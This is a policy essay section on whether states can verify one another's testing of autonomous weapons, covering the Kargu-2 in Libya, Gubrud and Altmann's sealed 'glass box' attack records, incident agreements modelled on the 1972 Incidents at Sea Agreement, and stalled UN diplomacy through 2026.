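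Rivalry and impatience are hard to separate completely, because slow procurement worries people more when they have a rival in mind. The appropriators mention both in the same paragraph, along with the growing cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Impatience and cost-cutting probably drove the decision, with competition making it easier to defend. The internal review that Hegseth cited would be better evidence. Rivalry would look more important if the review compared American test times with Chinese ones, and less important if it only counted duplicated jobs.

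If Washington made the cuts because it feared untested Chinese drones, evidence that China tests carefully might lead it to reverse them. But if it made them out of impatience with its own bureaucracy, such evidence would change little, and faster test methods would probably do more good.

### Testing under attack

Military competition does not always weaken testing. Ukraine faces much stronger competitive pressure than the United States, yet in some respects it has tested more as the war has gone on. For example, it held the common guidance test in September 2026, when its units were already using such systems in combat.

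When a Ukrainian guidance module fails, Ukraine loses the drone and the Russian truck it was targeting gets away, so the army has a good reason to find out which modules work. It also wants the answer soon, which favors short trials over long ones.

The same reasoning may explain why the September test included no civilian vehicles. Ukraine has more reason than many countries to care about attacks on the wrong vehicle, since the people in Russian-occupied towns are its own citizens. But those citizens cannot easily report a mistaken attack, and a unit that needs working drones this week gains little from a test that might delay the drones.

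## Whether states can check one another's testing

An army that knew its rival was testing properly would have less reason to cut its own tests. States have checked one another's compliance with arms agreements for decades, mostly by counting large objects such as missile launchers, but testing leaves inspectors much less to count.

### What an inspector could see

Counting is a good way to monitor large weapons. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of an arms embargo, used satellite imagery to identify six Hawk air defense systems that Turkey had sent there. Satellite imagery doesn't show whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, because the difference lies in the software.

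Even an inspector who read a drone's software and found the drone to be semi-autonomous could not rely on the result, because the army could, an hour after her visit, load a program that chooses its own targets.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for a group of scholars that wants a ban, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann wrote that converting a weapon to autonomous operation could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They considered it "virtually impossible" to prove that a program has no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

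Checking how well a state has tested a weapon is harder still. A state that secretly builds missiles has to run factories and move large objects, which others might detect, but skipping tests creates no such activity. An inactive test range could mean that the army is neglecting tests, has finished them, or is running them elsewhere.

Proof of good testing would also help a rival. Suppose the army shows its rival that the truck-hunting drone recognized 95 percent of uncovered trucks at noon but only 40 percent of netted trucks at dusk. The rival would probably believe these results, then buy netting and drive at dusk. If the army showed only the good results, the rival would have little reason to trust them.

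### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. Soldiers can fly it by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision. Its maker, STM, has said the drone's learning software works against both vehicles and people.

On March 27, 2020, Libya's UN-backed government announced an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel reported that uncrewed aircraft and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "fire, forget and find".

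The panel established which weapon had reached Libya, and it held Turkey responsible for sending it. Its account of the fighting leaves the more important questions open:

- **Did any Kargu-2 attack without a data link?** The panel described how soldiers had programmed the drones, which is not the same as describing a particular attack.
- **Had a soldier already marked the target?** If so, the attack was semi-autonomous even if the link was down. The word "find" suggests otherwise, but it is thin evidence.
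- **Did a Kargu-2 hit anyone?** Howitzers, rocket launchers and larger drones were firing at the same forces.

Experts who read the passage disagreed. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the Red Cross, reprints an article from The Verge that quotes two of them. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London said the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

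More wreckage would probably not have shown whether the drone was used autonomously. As Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A recovered computer might reveal which modes the drone had, but not which one the operator chose, unless it kept a log that survived the explosion. The best evidence would have been on the operator's console, which belonged to the side under suspicion.

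The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that whether the drone acted autonomously is the wrong question. He thinks it matters more whether the drone could tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or recognize someone wounded or surrendering, and whether commanders kept it away from civilians. He is right that proof of autonomy would not have revealed the drone's error rate. But a treaty that limits autonomous weapons cannot work unless someone can establish which attacks were autonomous.

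### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose to solve this problem by having states keep evidence that a person ordered each attack. Their system would work roughly as follows:

1. The state fits every control console with a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public.
2. The operator and the commander each have a physical key with an identity code, and the weapon does not work without the keys.
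3. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves what she saw, the commands she gave and a video of her hands on the controls. The state keeps this record.
4. The glass box calculates a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single bit. It stores the hash with the time.
5. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
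6. Inspectors from a treaty organization collect the hashes during regular visits.
7. If there is good reason to suspect that an attack was autonomous, the organization asks for the record and calculates its hash again. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since the attack, and the two times show whether the order came before the shot.

The inspectors would usually receive only hashes, which are useless as intelligence. In an inquiry, the state would reveal selected details of one attack. If the Libyan government had used such a system, it could have produced the records of the attacks on the convoys, or drawn suspicion by failing to.

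An army could cheat by keeping unregistered drones that have no glass box. It could also feed the console a staged video, though faking thousands of attacks would be difficult without someone revealing it. The easiest method is to have a soldier press the button for every target the software suggests without judging it, which would still produce a genuine record. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this by requiring that commanders have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's recognition, but that requirement would be hard to enforce.

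They would also open records only when an attack looks suspicious, and in a war with thousands of drone attacks a day, most attacks would never attract attention. Random checks would be stronger. If one attack in a hundred had no human decision behind it, a random sample of 300 records would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such attack. But the army would then have to show outsiders the records of 300 attacks.

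Jamming causes more trouble, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive the hash, and the impact usually destroys any recorder on board. The console still has a record if the soldier marked a truck before the link failed, but if the drone went on to choose its own target, there is no human decision to record. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would ban such a weapon, so they do not need a record of how well anyone tested it.

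States could adapt the same method to testing. Before an army fielded a new version of the drone, it could compute a separate hash for each chapter of its test report and give its rival only the hashes. If the drone later attacked a bus, the army could show its rival the chapter on buses and use the hash to prove that it had written the chapter before the attack.

A hash of a test report cannot show that the report is true, and an army could invent 3,000 flights. But sealing a false report would be risky for the army. If the report claimed one mistake in 1,000 flights and the army's drones then attacked a bus every week, the report would be evidence against the army.

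### Physical limits and visible behavior

Some rules could be checked without inspecting software. Gubrud and Altmann point out that a ban on uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check because most of them have no room for a crew. But it would also ban the remotely flown drones that Ukraine depends on, so it has little chance of being adopted.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) suggests limiting physical features or observable behavior where inspectors cannot check the AI itself. A treaty might cap the explosive charge and battery life of any attack drone small enough to buy by the thousand. An inspector would need only scales and a stopwatch, and an enemy could learn most of the same information from a captured drone. An army could cheat by fitting larger batteries after the visit, but it would have to store them and train soldiers to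 use them. Such limits would reduce the harm an untested drone could do, but they would not show whether anyone had tested it.

States can check limits on use if the limits concern places or types of weapon. Anyone with a phone can film an attack drone over a town. A rule against *autonomous* attacks in towns would be harder to check because, as with the Kargu-2, the film would not show whether a person or the software chose the target. A rule against all attack drones in towns would be much easier to check, but armies fighting in towns are unlikely to accept it.

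In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann call for routine inspections of sites where states develop, test or store nearly autonomous weapons. They expect that a powerful autonomous weapon would need so much development and testing that a state could hardly hide the program.

A state that secretly develops a banned weapon is likely to be caught if it tests the weapon in thousands of flights, but may not be if it tests it in only fifty. If inspectors find violations by looking for tests, cheaters have another reason to skip testing. A treaty that bans autonomous weapons might therefore make the remaining secret ones more dangerous.

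### Why some agreements last

Scharre and Lamberth studied past attempts at arms control to find out why some worked. They conclude that success depends on whether states want an agreement and whether it is feasible. States decide whether they want one by weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible they consider it. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can follow it, whether they can check on one another, and how many states have to take part.

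Clear rules have tended to survive better than complicated ones. The major powers mostly refrained from using gas against one another's armies in the Second World War, and "no gas" left little room for argument. Prewar rules allowed submarines to sink merchant ships only after their crews were safe, and both sides soon abandoned them.

Inspection is useful but not always necessary. Gubrud and Altmann note that states have usually respected the bans on expanding bullets and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, although neither ban includes compliance checks. Those weapons offered little military advantage, however, and Nasu is pessimistic about autonomous weapons for this reason. He thinks a treaty works only if states share an interest in it and the weapon's drawbacks for them outweigh its benefits, which is hard to judge before anyone knows what the weapon will be able to do.

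By these criteria, an agreement to test weapons properly has mixed prospects. States should prefer it to a ban, because they could keep the weapons and would lose only time. But "test adequately" is a very unclear rule. A more promising rule would set a minimum, for instance that no army fields a weapon designed to attack vehicles until it has flown past 3,000 civilian ones without attacking any. States could still lie about how many vehicles a weapon had passed, but the requirement itself would be clear.

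### Exchanging standards and testing together

States could tell one another how they test, including the number of trials, the conditions and the pass mark, without revealing results such as how a drone performed in snow. The United States already publishes some of this in Directive 3000.09 and its testing guidebook. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* gives a practical reason for states to share more: testing autonomous weapons takes a lot of money and expertise, and cooperation could help states find good methods and reduce the cost.

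A state can ignore the testing standard it publishes, but the standard still gives outsiders something to compare with what they can see. If an army says that every new version of a weapon gets 3,000 test flights, and satellites show its only suitable range in use for two weeks at 20 flights a day, about 2,700 flights are unaccounted for. The army could answer that it flew them elsewhere. This check could catch gross neglect, but it could not distinguish a good test from a poor one with the same number of flights.

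Cummings wants countries to build AI test ranges together, and rivals could in principle share one. Each army would bring a sealed drone, the range's staff would fly it past vehicles the army had not seen in advance, and the rival would learn only whether the drone passed.

Even this would reveal a good deal, because the staff would see how the drone searches and what causes it to make mistakes. The army could also bring one program to the test and field another. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. A hash of the tested software would help, because a rival that later captured a drone and could read its memory could check whether the program was the one that had passed. But armies that update their drones every few weeks would have to return to the center just as often, or the hashes would stop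 matching even when no one had cheated.

Rival states could start with a narrower test of whether each side's drones spare ambulances, school buses and aid convoys. Neither army gains by hitting these, and neither would have to reveal how its drones find tanks. The main risk is that an enemy that knew exactly what makes a drone spare an ambulance could paint its trucks to match. The law of war forbids this, but nobody yet has a way to make drones detect the disguise.

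### Agreements that need no inspectors

Some agreements work without access to the other side's weapons because each side can see whether the other is complying. The best precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose warships had been harassing and sometimes colliding with each other. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by pointing guns at each other's ships, and to use agreed signals. Their officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not end all harassment. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement limited neither side's fleet, which is partly why both could accept it.

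In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could set rules for how uncrewed boats and aircraft behave when they meet, and a procedure for when something goes wrong. For the two squadrons of drone boats in the disputed strait, the most useful rule might be that no boat may automatically return heavier fire than it received. Each side would be able to detect violations from its own boats' recordings, without access to the other's software. The rule would also force both navies to test how their boats respond to fire, a test the careless side had skipped.

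An incident agreement could also make excuses easier to believe. In the earlier border example, the drone's owner says that a fatal attack was a malfunction. Suppose the agreement required the owner to hand over the drone's sealed record within a day. Suppose also that an owner whose drone had really malfunctioned could always do so, while one that had ordered the attack could produce a convincing fake only one time in ten.

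| Chance of such a malfunction that night | Chance that somebody ordered the attack, before the record | After a convincing record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1% |

The record helps most when the other government is undecided. If that government was already almost sure that the attack was deliberate, even a good record still leaves it seeing an even chance that it was. That does little to reassure a leader deciding whether to retaliate.

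Horowitz and Scharre suggest a simpler measure, which is to mark autonomous systems with a shared signal. Ships already carry lights at night that show whether they are fishing, towing or unable to steer, and a similar signal could tell other crews that they are dealing with a machine. A fishing captain could then give it more room, and an officer would not mistake a software fault for a threat. However, the signal would reveal the machine's position, and a navy could make a crewed boat look uncrewed or an uncrewed boat look crewed. States would probably use the signals honestly in peacetime, when both sides want to avoid accidents, and turn them off as soon as a war began.

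All these measures suit machines that meet in peacetime, mostly at sea and in the air. They would be of little use for the truck-hunting drone in wartime, because it is supposed to attack the other side and its civilian victims have no military unit there to record the violation.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

A state can also reduce the danger from a rival's untested weapons by helping the rival make them safer. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without a code, because American officials worried that a rogue officer or an ally might try to use a weapon stationed in Europe. The officials then described the general idea openly, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

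The Americans had good reason to share the idea of locks for nuclear weapons. An unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so a lock on a Soviet bomb protected them too, and it did not make the bomb more powerful or accurate. Because the Americans shared only the idea, Soviet engineers could build their own version without having to trust American equipment. It is unclear how much difference this made, since the Soviet leadership had its own reasons for keeping tight control of its warheads and might have developed locks anyway.

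Sharing gets harder when it goes beyond ideas, as a later case shows. Sanger and Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but had decided it could not legally share the locks themselves. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch".

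For autonomous weapons, the closest equivalent to a lock is the simple monitor that shuts a drone down after ten minutes or when it leaves its area. An army could publish the monitor's design and the method for proving that it works, so that a rival could build one from scratch. Publishing these would give an enemy little advantage. However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's warning that safer technology can encourage deployment applies here too.

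Sharing methods for testing the choice of target is more likely than sharing a lock to make a rival's weapons more effective. Pictures that reveal when software mistakes buses for trucks would help a rival spare buses, but fixing those mistakes would also help it waste fewer drones and so destroy more trucks. Davidovic and Regan acknowledge this drawback. It seems acceptable for pictures of ambulances and buses, which mainly protect civilians, but not for pictures of tanks under camouflage. Sharing also gives away less than it once would have, because commercial AI has made public much of what a rival needs to test an image recognizer.

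### Where diplomacy stands

The most specific international promise about testing is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. States that endorse it agree that their military AI should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" within well-defined uses and throughout its life. They also agree that if a system keeps learning after they field it, they should make sure its critical safety features still work. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding, and a state can endorse it without showing anyone evidence of its testing.

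A series of summits on military AI has lost support. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about a third of attending countries signed the declaration on the day, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Delegates told her that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements later that month, compared with more than 50 for the first summit's document and more than 60 for the second's. The declaration was the first of the three documents that neither the United States nor China supported. The list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states, including Ukraine and Turkey.

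UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons have had wide support, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the 2025 resolution, and China abstained. That resolution, which only encouraged further work toward negotiations, had 164 states in favor and six opposed in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The year before, 166 states had supported a similar one. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

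| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | Launched it | No | No |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 states | Against | Abstained | Against |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 45 states | No | No | No |

States with a combined record like this could hardly agree on inspections, and in November 2026 they struggled to agree even on wording. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In September its expert group had agreed on possible elements of an instrument, but not on what kind of instrument it would be, according to the transcript of a United Nations meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked the treaty's review conference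 in Geneva to start negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

The convention decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank over the final days of the conference. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but Farge also reports hours of argument over a few words.

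1. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
2. On Friday the supporters offered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain.
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was a plan to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. Russia still objected. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

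The expert group will now work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus. The United States favored voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to Jurist. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Since Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", it is very unlikely to accept glass boxes on its drones by 2028.

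Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to negotiate outside the convention. Supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, though without the major military powers. A new treaty of that kind could set test standards for its members and the companies that supply them, but members would not learn from it how Russia tests. An incident agreement is more modest but more likely to succeed, because two rival navies can sign one without asking the other 126 states.
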